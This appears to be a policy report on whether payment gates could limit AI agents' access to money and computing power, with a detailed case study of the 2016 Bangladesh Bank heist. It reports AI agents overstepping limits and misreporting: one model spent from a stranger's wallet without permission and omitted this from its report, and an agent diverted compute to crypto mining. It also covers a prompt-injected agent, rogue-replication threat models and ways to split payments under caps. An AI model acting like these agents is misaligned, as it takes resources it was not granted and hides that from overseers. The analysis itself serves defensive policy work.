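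Freelance sites and advertising platforms mostly pay out in small sums, so a gate on large transfers would miss this kind of income.

### Getting money from people

An AI agent can't open an ordinary bank account by itself. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that an agent has no passport, tax number or legal status, so a person or company has to sponsor it. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that in regulated finance, the sponsor also has to get the agent through identity and money-laundering checks, and someone has to accept liability for what the agent does. A cryptocurrency wallet requires none of this, because anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can start using one.

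People are giving AI agents more financial access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public software connectors that let AI models use financial tools, and sorted them by how much freedom they give the model. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let models make transfers and trades instead of just reading data. The report covers only public listings, which don't show how much money the models moved.

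AI agents have also lost money. Marino and Juels describe one agent, Lobstar Wilde, that meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had given it malicious instructions. A cap or a short delay could have prevented both losses, and the operators would have welcomed either. No bank handled the payments, so these safeguards would have had to be in the agents' wallets.

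Some ways of funding an agent are more visible than others. If an operator moves $5 million into a new company's account for the agent to use, there is one large transfer, which looks like any other investment. No transfer is needed when the operator gives the agent a login to an existing account.

### Stealing money

Fraudsters already steal large sums by wire through business email compromise, in which they pose as an employee or supplier and ask for a payment. Victims lost $2.9 billion this way in 2023, according to *Small models, big threats* (2026), which examines what criminals could do with small AI models. The network equipment maker Ubiquiti lost more than $46 million in 2015 after fraudsters impersonating employees asked their colleagues for wire transfers. Because the victim's own staff send the money, the bank sees a real customer with valid credentials.

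Ransomware gangs lock victims' files and usually demand payment in cryptocurrency. Victims worldwide paid them $813 million in 2024, according to figures from the tracing firm Chainalysis quoted in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The paper also models a gang of ten people who attack 200 targets a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and collect an average of $165,000 per success. That comes to about $2.1 million a year before costs. Thieves stole far more than that in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October 2026.

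People run these crimes today, but AI agents might take over some of them. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed how far a population of AI agents could grow without human support. It estimated that agents capturing 5% of business email fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Using the $2.9 billion figure, 5% would be lower, at $145 million, but that would still pay for about 6,600 high-end chips running all year at $2.50 an hour each. METR thought that agents, not being legitimate businesses, might struggle to buy data-centre chips but could use consumer graphics cards, which ordinary shops sell. The 5% share is an illustration, and agents would have to keep it while banks and the police responded.

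In June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app at OpenAI's request and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. When it couldn't get free tokens, it paid the fees from a wallet it didn't have permission to use, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens had little real value, but *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the wallet belonged to a stranger and that the model left the episode out of its report.

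The model sought money to finish a job and didn't try to build up a reserve. That fits METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Taking computing power without paying

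An Alibaba AI agent mined cryptocurrency using chips that Alibaba was already paying for, so there was no new payment for a bank to question. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that describes the agent's model, says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the research team's training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, then found that the agent had diverted some of the computing power it had been given to mining.

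*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported in October 2026 that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The victims may eventually pay a larger computing bill, but to their bank this looks like an ordinary payment to a supplier.

A payment gate might even encourage this kind of theft by making honest purchases harder. Computer security has to do the work here.

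### How well models do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute has tested several of these skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of what an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On the 11 evaluations the Institute tracked, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

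Models did best at simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power. They struggled more with copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines. The Institute considered them unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. That rate is low for one agent but not very reassuring if thousands can try. The results cover only models released up to October 2025, and newer ones are more capable.

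Identity checks matter most for a payment gate. If AI systems learn to pass real checks as well as they pass simplified ones, they will be able to get extra identities easily, and a cap on each person's payments will slow them much less.

### How agents pay

To pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, an agent needs only the private key that signs its transactions. If the agent alone holds the key, nobody else has to approve a payment, and the only limit is the balance.

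Owners can keep more control by holding the money in their own wallet and granting the agent an allowance, which lets it draw up to a set amount. They can also use a programmable wallet, which checks each payment against their rules before releasing it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes rules that limit how often an agent can pay or how much it can spend in total. The owner can later withdraw the allowance or tighten the rules, but can't reverse a payment that the blockchain has already recorded.

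The x402 standard, developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets websites charge agents directly. When an agent requests a paid page or service, the website replies with a price, a currency and an address to pay. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached, and the website delivers the page or service. A company called a facilitator may handle the blockchain transaction. Nobody needs an account with the seller, and any spending limit has to come from the agent's wallet. The payment company Stripe started supporting x402 in February 2026. The next month it launched its own standard for machine payments, which Visa is helping extend to cards.

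Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to prove that an agent has permission to buy something. The permission consists of signed "mandates" for the purchase and the payment, which the other parties can check. A mandate can include extra conditions. AP2 also produces receipts and supports payment in stablecoins or ordinary money.

Card networks have adapted their existing systems for AI agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a digital token that stands in for the card number and works only within the limits the cardholder has authorised. Each purchase still needs its own approval, which is slow and expensive if an agent makes thousands of tiny purchases. Xu notes that card processors typically charge about 30 cents plus a percentage. That fee would take nearly all of the average x402 payment, which is 33 cents.

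| Method | Who authorises a payment | What limits it | Who can stop further payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet that only the agent controls | The agent | The balance | A stablecoin issuer, by freezing the tokens |
| Allowance or programmable wallet | The agent, within the owner's rules | The allowance or rules | The owner |
| x402 | Whoever controls the wallet | The wallet's rules, if it has any | Whoever controls the wallet |
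| AP2 | The user, by signing a mandate | The terms of the mandate | The user, or the firm that processes the payment |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The cardholder in advance, then the card issuer each time | The token's limits and the card's | The cardholder or the issuer |

Denton's proposed caps would be easiest to add to cards and programmable wallets, which already check transactions against limits. Nobody could enforce a cap on a wallet that only the AI agent controls.

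So far, agents' payments to each other have been tiny compared with bank transfers. x402 carried roughly $50 million in its first nine months, about as much as Fedwire moves in one second of its business day.

### What a payment record leaves out

Spending limits also do little to restrict what an agent can do with its purchases. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent with permission to spend $20 on one isolated computer that can only read data. The price, mandate and receipt are in order, but the cloud provider delivers a machine with administrator rights. The payment record would look the same if the provider had delivered the right machine. Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor with access only to the transaction can't reliably decide whether to let an agent use what it bought, because identical transactions can have different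 results.

Some of their examples involve no net spending. An agent with permission to run one free worker program could sign up for four under different names. An agent could also return a purchase for a refund but keep a working password that came with it, which would lower its spending total without reducing its access.

In one proposed design, software holds each new resource in quarantine until it has checked what the resource can do. In tests on prepared sequences of events, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It assumes that every purchase and every later use goes through the controlling software. An operator who wants to restrain an agent could arrange that, but a regulator probably couldn't impose it on an operator who refuses to install the software.

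### Does cryptocurrency create new dangers?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that giving them ordinary money doesn't, partly because blockchain payments are hard to stop, reverse or trace.

Marino and Juels also worry about smart contracts, the blockchain programs that move tokens automatically. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Switching off the agent wouldn't stop the scheme, because the contract runs on the blockchain and in most cases even its creator can't change or delete it. Smart contracts could also help an agent hire strangers who have no reason to trust it, since the program guarantees payment on delivery. Marino and Juels think developers should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability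 in itself, because an agent can easily swap it for many other things.

An agent may not need to change its tokens into ordinary money to buy computing power. Qu and colleagues mention services that already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and some cloud services accept it too. Xu wants to go further and let agents bid for chips that owners list on a blockchain, with payment coming from the agents' own wallets. Xu presents this as a benefit because it frees agents from depending on people, but Marino and Juels worry about that independence.

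The argument that these dangers are new is less convincing. People already use cryptocurrency for fraud and money laundering, and a simple script can control a wallet without AI, as Gong points out. AI would mostly add scale and the ability to respond when a plan fails. Blockchains also keep a permanent public record of payments, which can help investigators if they can connect an address to a person.

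In the incidents that Marino and Juels open with, Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt lost money, and Alibaba's firewall exposed the mining agent. None of the incidents shows an agent building up resources beyond anyone's control, but the two losses support the point about reversibility, because a bank might have been able to recover some of the money. Marino and Juels suggest testing what agents can do on a blockchain before release, building kill switches into contracts that agents deploy, and adapting fraud detection to look for agents.

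### How much computing power a transfer buys

In September 2026, specialist cloud providers charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that companies use to train and run large AI models. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of an AI system for scientific research, lists these prices and the higher ones charged by the biggest providers. Microsoft charged $6.98 an hour, and Amazon, which rented H100s in groups of eight, charged $6.88 an hour for each GPU.

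At $2.50 per GPU-hour, an average Fedwire transfer of $5.2 million would pay for 2.08 million GPU-hours, or 1,000 GPUs for about 87 days. At Amazon's price, it would pay for the same 1,000 GPUs for about a month. The table shows how many GPUs some of the other sums in this section would rent for a full year at $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 per GPU.

| Source of money | Amount | GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
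| Blogging agent, if it earned $200 every week | $10,400 | 0.5 |
| Modelled ransomware gang, one year | $2.1 million | 96 |
| One average Fedwire transfer | $5.2 million | 237 |
| Ubiquiti theft | $46 million | 2,100 |
| All x402 payments in nine months | $50 million | 2,300 |
| 5% of business email fraud in 2023 | $145 million | 6,600 |

Someone who rents computing power doesn't need to pay for months of it at once. A $100 payment buys 40 hours on one GPU. Renting 1,000 GPUs costs $60,000 a day, which could be paid with 60 card payments of $1,000. If an operator spread the rental over 100 accounts with ten GPUs each, each account would spend only $600 a day. A gate on transfers above $1 million would not apply to any of these payments.

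Small purchases of computing power have drawbacks. Cloud providers often limit how much new customers can rent, and their own fraud checks may link accounts that behave alike. GPUs spread across many accounts are poorly suited to training a large model, which requires fast connections between them, but much better suited to running many copies of an existing model. Controls on large transfers would therefore slow an operator who wants to train a new model more than one who wants to run many agents.

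Slow bank settlement would delay someone who buys GPUs outright more than someone who rents them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) gives reported prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 per data-centre GPU. A thousand would cost $25 million to $40 million, excluding the building and electricity, and a seller would normally expect a bank transfer for that much.

### AI companies spend lawfully

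AI companies and their cloud providers make many purchases of this size. According to the same paper, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Fedwire moves more than the 2026 total in an average hour.

Fraud checks are not meant to stop these payments, because the company wants to make them. If the managers start to rely on an AI system to decide what to buy, the payments will look the same. The UK AI Security Institute's tests and the theft cases concern agents that get money without a willing sponsor, but an AI system inside a rich company could have access to far more computing power without stealing anything or opening an account.

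A gate on these operators would instead need a spending rule, such as a law requiring a licence for any company that spends more than a set amount on computing power in a year. Legislators would have to decide whether to count rented GPUs and purchases by subsidiaries, and how to treat a cloud provider that buys GPUs for thousands of customers. Denton's caps don't cover this spending, because they apply to agents' wallets and here the company itself pays.

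Banks may also be the wrong place to enforce such a rule. A bank that processes a $30 million payment to a server manufacturer doesn't know whether the buyer is getting AI chips or ordinary storage. The manufacturer does know, and so does a cloud provider that rents out its own GPUs. Payment records would be more useful for tracking spending on things like labour and advertising, where a company can buy from many suppliers and none of them sees the total. The company's bank could add up those payments, but only if the company uses one bank.

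The limit would also be hard to set. Renting 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour costs about $22 million a year, so a limit meant to prevent that would have to be lower. Many ordinary companies spend that much on computing, and they would need licences too.

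## The Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016

In February 2016, thieves ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million from the account of Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh. The New York Fed held back about $850 million. Another $20 million was sent to Sri Lanka and returned. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared into casinos.

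The case is a useful test of payment gates because the orders had to pass several checks, run by different institutions for different purposes. It is also a fairly easy test, because Bangladesh Bank hadn't given the orders and would have objected if anyone had reached it in time. An operator who wants an AI system's payments to go through would confirm them.

The fullest account is a 2016 Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer. Many of the details from Manila come from lawsuits that Bangladesh Bank brought against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the money. The judges had to assume the allegations were true at that stage of the lawsuits, and RCBC denies that it was part of the plot.

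### From Thursday to Tuesday

Bangladesh Bank kept an average of $1 billion in its New York account and used it for 85% of its international transactions, according to the federal court opinion in *Bangladesh Bank v. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation* (Schofield, 2020). The thieves, whom US prosecutors identify as North Korean hackers, tricked employees into installing malicious software and eventually reached the system that sends the bank's SWIFT messages. They waited until the evening of Thursday 4 February, just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend and a Monday holiday in the Philippines.

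The first order, for a $20 million transfer to an account in Sri Lanka, reached the New York Fed just after 9:55 a.m., when it was 8:55 p.m. in Dhaka. Another 34 orders followed. None named the correspondent banks that would pass the money on, so the Fed rejected all 35 and sent messages explaining the problem. The thieves, who controlled Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system, sent the orders again with the missing details between about 12:30 and 2 p.m. New York time.

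This time five orders, worth $101 million, went through automatically, and the Fed held the other 30. *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Masley, 2022), a New York state court decision, gives slightly different counts. In that version, the thieves first sent 36 orders, the Fed paid one straight away, and the thieves corrected and resent 34. Both versions add up to 70 messages, the number in Schofield's opinion.

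At the end of the New York working day, Fed staff sent Bangladesh Bank a question about 12 of the orders, noting that the payees were individuals. It was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka, and the thieves had sabotaged the system so that the bank's staff wouldn't see such messages.

A Bangladesh Bank official came in at about 10:30 on Friday morning to collect the SWIFT messages, which normally printed automatically, but the printer had produced nothing. The official assumed it was broken, as it had been before, asked colleagues to fix it and left at 11:15. By 12:30 p.m. everyone else had left too.

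The $81 million had arrived in four RCBC accounts in Manila. Someone had opened them in May 2015 under false names, with $500 in each, and nobody had used them since. On Friday afternoon $22.7 million moved from one of them into another account, opened 13 minutes earlier. An operations manager at RCBC noticed the transfers and reported them at 5:49 p.m. The bank froze the accounts at around 7 p.m. but released them about 45 minutes later. In its complaint against RCBC, Bangladesh Bank (2019) says the branch manager had told senior staff that the account holders were wealthy casino clients and that the transfers were expected. It was then about 6:30 a.m. on Friday in New York, and the Fed had not yet begun its full review of the orders.

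That review started later on Friday. Fed staff noticed that the word "Jupiter" in the orders matched a name on a sanctions list, and sent two more messages to Dhaka. One asked about four of the five payments the Fed had already made, and the other about the 30 it was holding. Nobody replied, and the Fed didn't try to reach Dhaka any other way.

Staff in Dhaka printed the messages at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday and realised what had happened. SWIFT was still not working properly, so they found an email address on the Fed's website and sent three emails, the first of which asked the Fed to stop all payments immediately. But Fed staff read that inbox only on weekdays. Bangladesh Bank also tried phoning and faxing the Fed, but those numbers were for weekday use too.

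On Sunday at 6:54 a.m., someone logged RCBC off SWIFT. Bangladesh Bank got its own connection working on Monday, and at around 1 a.m. New York time it told the New York Fed that all 35 orders were fake. Staff there would have seen the message when they came in at 7:30. Late that afternoon in Dhaka, Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to stop the payments and freeze the accounts, but RCBC was still logged off. On Monday evening in New York, the Fed told Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted the correspondent banks.

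RCBC logged back on at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday and received the requests. The four accounts still held about $58 million. Between 10:24 and 11:37 a.m., branch staff moved almost all of it elsewhere within RCBC. The bank froze the accounts at 3:31 p.m., when they contained $68,336.

Over the next few days, a money-transfer company, Philrem, changed much of the money into pesos and passed it on. According to Schofield, $29 million went to the Solaire casino, $31 million in cash to people who played there, and $20 million to the owner of the Midas casino.

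The speed of settlement doesn't explain most of this loss. About 72% of the $81 million sat in four accounts from Friday until Tuesday morning because the branch was closed. Bangladesh Bank knew about the theft for nearly 68 hours of that time, and the New York Fed probably knew for almost 14 hours, counting from 7:30 on Monday morning. The Fedwire payments were final, so only RCBC could freeze the money. It received Bangladesh Bank's requests more than an hour before the branch began emptying the accounts, but it didn't freeze the accounts until almost nothing was left.

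### Which system moved the money

The Fed received the orders over SWIFT and sent the money out over Fedwire. Masley describes four Fedwire payments to accounts that RCBC held at three American banks: $6 million and $20 million to Wells Fargo, $30 million to Bank of New York Mellon and $25 million to Citibank. The finance magazine CFO, citing Bangladesh Bank, also reported that the money went by Fedwire. RCBC then credited the four accounts in Manila and charged $50,646 in fees, about 0.06% of the $81 million total.

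On Fedwire, these were ordinary payments from the New York Fed to large American banks, which had the legal right to receive them. They would also have been hard to pick out by size, because the New York Fed handled about $800 billion of payments a day at the time, and even the full $951 million was about 0.1% of that.

The orders themselves contained more clues. One described a $20 million payment as engineering consulting fees for a power plant, and another said $25 million was for a bridge project, but both payments were going to the personal accounts of people in Manila. A person who read the purpose and the payee together might well have questioned the payments.

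### What each check tested

SWIFT's authentication correctly confirmed that the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's system. An FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice in 2018 describes them as authenticated messages that the bank had not authorised. Checking the credentials more carefully in New York would not have helped, because they were genuine. Any control that checks whether an order carries a valid key has the same limit. It will stop an outsider who lacks the key, but not a thief or an AI agent that has taken over the computer where the key is used.

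The formatting check tested whether the orders contained the information the Fed needed to send the money. It was the only check that stopped all 35 orders, but it held them for just a few hours because the Fed told the thieves what was missing. That helps an honest sender fix a mistake, but a check meant to prevent theft should probably treat 35 badly formatted orders in one morning as a reason to call someone.

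Sanctions screening checked whether a payment might go to a person or company under American sanctions. RCBC's branch was on Jupiter Street in Makati, part of greater Manila. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under sanctions against Iran. A source familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Das and Spicer that it was a "total fluke" that the Fed hadn't paid the whole sum.

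This coincidence did more to stop the theft than fraud detection did, because the Fed had designed its checks mainly to catch sanctions violations and money laundering. The Fed itself would have broken American law by violating sanctions, whereas it considered SWIFT and the customer mainly responsible for preventing unauthorised orders. Staff could therefore hold a payment over a possible sanctions match, but they usually looked for unusual patterns the day after, although credit card companies could already detect such patterns in real time.

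The later review looked at the right things, but it began after five of the payments were final. On Thursday evening, staff were already worried that the payees were individuals, and on Friday they went through all of the orders by hand. They also sent their questions only over SWIFT, so Bangladesh Bank, the one party that could have said the orders were false, never saw them. The thieves didn't have to answer, because clients like Bangladesh often took up to three days to reply and silence looked normal.

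The $20 million for Sri Lanka came back because of a spelling mistake. Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016) reported that the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" in the name of the payee, supposedly a non-profit. Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Masley's decision instead credits the bank in Sri Lanka, Pan Asia Banking Corporation, with flagging the payment. Either way, an intermediary or receiving bank with no duty to Bangladesh Bank caught a payment that the New York Fed had let through.

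RCBC's check was in some ways the best of them. An employee saw tens of millions of dollars arrive in accounts that had never been used and raised the alarm within hours, and the bank froze the money. But before the bank lifted the freeze, its reviewers relied on the branch manager to tell them whether the customers were genuine. A Philippine court later convicted her of money laundering.

### Did the gate work, or was it luck?

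The Fed held back $850 million of the $951 million the thieves tried to take, or 89%. Someone arguing for payment gates could point out that this was one of the largest attempted bank thefts in history and that most of it failed at a payment gate.

But the 89% isn't a success rate, because holding the 30 orders was closer to one lucky catch than to 30 separate ones. The orders came from the same thieves on the same day, and many of the payments were going to the same branch, so they tended to be held or paid together. If the thieves had picked a branch on another street, the Fed might have held only the 12 orders that had worried its staff on Thursday. Paying the other 18 would have cost Bangladesh Bank about $510 million more, at the average size of the held orders.

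The sanctions check that happened to stop 30 of the orders was unreliable, since four of the five orders that the Fed paid also contained the word "Jupiter". *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) quotes a source who said that some of the false names on those four orders also appeared on held orders. The New York Fed said it had held the 30 orders for sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent. It didn't publicly explain why it paid the other five.

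The hold began mostly by luck, but it kept all $850 million in place while Dhaka was unreachable for most of two days. Of the $101 million that had already left, Bangladesh Bank recovered $20 million within days and about $15 million later, or 35% in total. Without the spelling mistake, it might have recovered nearer 15%. This supports checking payments before settlement, though a sanctions list is a poor tool for detecting theft.

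### A simple rule that would have stopped it

There were better warning signs. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent the New York Fed 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none was to an individual. On 4 February it appeared to send an average month's worth of orders in one morning. Most were to individuals, and together they totalled nearly all of the bank's usual balance.

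The table compares simple rules the Fed could have applied to the account. The last column shows how many of the 285 ordinary orders each rule would have delayed.

| Rule | Effect on the five payments | Ordinary orders delayed in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm by phone any payment to an individual | Stops four, worth $81 million | None |
| Confirm every payment by phone | Stops all five | All 285 |
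| Hold payments to new payees for two working days | Stops all five | Somewhere between 0 and 285, depending on how many payees were new |
| Cap payments at $20 million a day | Limits the loss to $40 million by Monday morning | Unknown, because the size of ordinary orders isn't public |
| Pause the account after ten orders in a day | Stops all five, if the Fed paid none of the first batch | Probably very few |

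Phone confirmation works only if the Fed refuses to pay until somebody answers. The five orders went through around midnight Dhaka time, with a weekend ahead. A genuine order sent at that hour might have had to wait until Sunday for an answer and Monday for payment. A central bank paying an engineering company could usually tolerate that delay, but it would be much worse for a payment due the same day.

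The length of a hold on new payees also matters, because a hold that ends automatically helps only if somebody notices the fraud in time. A 24-hour hold would have ended early on Friday afternoon in New York, about 12 hours before staff in Dhaka saw the fraudulent orders. It would have helped only if the Fed's own review had reached the right conclusion by then. A hold of two working days would have lasted until early Monday afternoon, several hours after the Fed received the message that all the orders were fake.

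A daily cap of $20 million would have limited the damage without stopping the theft. By keeping their orders under the cap, the thieves could have taken $20 million on Thursday and another $20 million on Friday. Even a limit of five orders a day, which seems strict for an account that averaged fewer than two, would have allowed as many orders as actually got through.

The most attractive rule is to phone the customer before paying an individual. It would have prevented the whole $81 million loss and delayed none of the 285 ordinary orders. It would not have stopped the payment to the supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, but a rule about new payees would have.

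These rules are easy to pick in hindsight, and thieves who knew them would adapt, for example by opening accounts in the names of companies. Bangladesh Bank was also an unusually predictable customer. Many commercial banks send far more payments to far more payees, so the same rules would delay much more of their business.

For the New York Fed's foreign accounts, though, the burden looks manageable. The Fed had about 250 such account holders, mostly central banks. If all of them sent as many orders as Bangladesh Bank, phoning about every order would mean up to 500 calls a day, too many for a team of about ten people. Phoning only about payments to individuals, payments to new payees and sudden bursts of orders would probably take a small fraction of those calls.

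### The New York Fed's defence

The New York Fed said soon after the theft that there was no evidence of a break-in to its systems, that it had followed normal procedures, and that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the instructions, according to Fortune's *Here’s How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). Its top lawyer, Thomas Baxter, told a member of Congress that its procedures for checking transfers "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer", according to *Bangladesh reserve heist*, a news report on a congressional inquiry.

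An internal Bangladesh Bank document quoted by Fortune (2016) called the payments a "major lapse" by the New York Fed and discussed suing it for compensation.

The Fed's defence is convincing about who was responsible for the break-in. A police forensics expert said that Bangladesh Bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect its SWIFT computers. SWIFT's logs suggested that a user account inside the bank had been compromised. The defence is weaker about what happened after Thursday evening. By then Fed staff had doubts about 12 orders from a customer that had just tried to empty its account, but they asked about them only by SWIFT. They could have phoned, even if the Fed had no duty to detect theft.

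A source told Das and Spicer that the Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its foreign account holders. A hotline would have helped on Saturday afternoon in Dhaka, when it was early morning in New York. It wouldn't have stopped the five payments, because nobody at Bangladesh Bank knew about them on Thursday.

### SWIFT's reforms

SWIFT also denied responsibility, but it made more changes. In 2016 it started the Customer Security Programme, which sets security standards for the computers that banks connect to its network. Banks must report every year whether they meet the mandatory standards, and other banks can ask to see these reports before doing business with them. SWIFT later required an independent assessment to support each report, because a bank with poor security may not assess itself accurately.

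The programme is meant to prevent break-ins, while Payment Controls, a service that SWIFT introduced in 2018, is meant to limit what thieves can do after one. It compares a bank's outgoing orders with limits the bank has set and with the bank's past behaviour, and it can hold an unusual order until someone at the bank releases it. The comparison runs on SWIFT's computers, so thieves who control the bank's machines can't simply switch it off. Payment Controls could have flagged the orders of 4 February for their number, timing and payees if Bangladesh Bank had been using it with sensible limits.

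There is some evidence that SWIFT's rules had an effect. SWIFT reported in 2019 that thieves had moved from fraudulent orders of more than $10 million each to orders of between $250,000 and $2 million. Stealing $81 million in orders of $2 million would take 41 successful orders, and each could be detected. But thieves might have switched to smaller orders only because they had learned what attracts attention. The smaller orders also don't show how many attempts succeeded, or whether banks improved because of SWIFT's rules or because the Bangladesh case had frightened them.

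Thefts through SWIFT also continued for a while. In October 2017, North Korean hackers transferred about $60 million out of Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. Banks' first deadline for reporting on their security was the end of 2017, so this theft is weak evidence about whether the finished programme works.

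### Ten years of trying to get the money back

About $66.4 million is still missing. On 25 November 2026, police in Dhaka failed for the hundredth time to deliver their investigation report to the court, which gave them until 30 December (bdnews24, 2026). In June they had sent the Attorney General a draft charge sheet naming 64 people and organisations (Ekushey TV, 2026).

The Philippines moved faster, and its central bank fined RCBC a record 1 billion pesos in August 2016. The fine was worth about $21 million at the time, more than the country has returned to Bangladesh. In January 2019 a court convicted the RCBC branch manager on eight counts of money laundering. The sentence was 32 to 56 years in prison and a $109 million fine, according to BusinessWorld's *Bangladesh sues RCBC over cyberheist at New York Fed* (2019).

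Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC and others in an American federal court that same month. By then the New York Fed was supporting the bank's efforts to recover the money. In March 2020, Schofield dismissed the federal racketeering claim, because a single theft over a fairly short time didn't amount to the "pattern" that the law requires, and declined to hear the remaining state-law claims. Bangladesh Bank filed a new suit in a New York state court in May 2020.

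RCBC argued that a New York court should not hear the case because the harm had begun with the hack in Bangladesh. Masley (2023) disagreed in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, because the money had left an account in New York and could not have moved on without RCBC's American correspondent accounts. RCBC's use of this chokepoint gave New York courts power over a bank in the Philippines.

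An appeals court largely upheld that decision in February 2024. It dismissed three claims of conversion (taking someone else's property) but let the rest go ahead, according to Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024). The New York Appellate Digest adds that the court found New York had no jurisdiction over four of RCBC's current and former employees. RCBC later tried again to move the case elsewhere and failed, InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied* reported nearly ten years after the theft. The courts have spent much of that time deciding where to hold the case.

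### AI and the computers at the edge of the system

The thieves first emailed Bangladesh Bank's staff in late January 2015 and stole the money about a year later. They broke into an endpoint, one of the computers that a bank uses to connect to Fedwire or SWIFT's central systems, and not into those systems themselves. Thousands of banks have such computers.

AI models are making this kind of break-in cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. It also didn't simulate a bank's payment office. But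 the network was hardened and had no weaknesses planted for the models to find, while Bangladesh Bank had no firewall.

Mueller reports that banks had already warned the Treasury in 2026 that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Fed's payment systems. In April the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the heads of the largest banks and the chair of the Federal Reserve to discuss the risks from Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. A later executive order set up voluntary reviews of advanced models and put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cybersecurity.

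Much of that concern is about an attack that shuts down a payment system. Banks have worked with the Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to move money during an outage. Those backups would not help against a theft like the one in 2016, in which every system worked and carried out the orders it received.

AI would also remove some of the luck that limited the theft. The thieves left the correspondent banks out of their orders, which delayed them by a few hours, and misspelled "foundation", which cost them $20 million. Current language models rarely make spelling mistakes, and an AI agent could check the format of an order before sending it. It could also study a bank's past orders and avoid sending a month's worth in one morning. Checks that rely on thieves being careless or conspicuous will become less useful.

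Receiving the money may remain the harder part. Besides access to a computer in Dhaka, the thieves needed accounts in false names, opened nine months in advance, and, according to Bangladesh Bank, help from people inside RCBC. An AI system might find it easier to open accounts online than to recruit a branch manager, but a bank can still question a $30 million deposit into an account that has held $500 since May.

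Phone confirmation would also remain fairly effective if the paying bank makes the call, uses a number it already has on file, and doesn't pay until someone answers. AI can imitate a banker's voice, but this helps a thief only if the call reaches them. A bank whose phones run over the same network as its payment computers would need a separate phone line.

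## Laws and schemes that delay or recall suspicious payments

Bangladesh Bank's request to freeze its money failed even though it reached the Philippine bank before the branch had emptied the accounts. Other recalls succeed, and several governments have given banks and police more power to hold a payment before it leaves. Most of these schemes deal with fraud against households and businesses, so they have handled far more cases than there have been attacks on central banks.

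### Recalling money that has already gone

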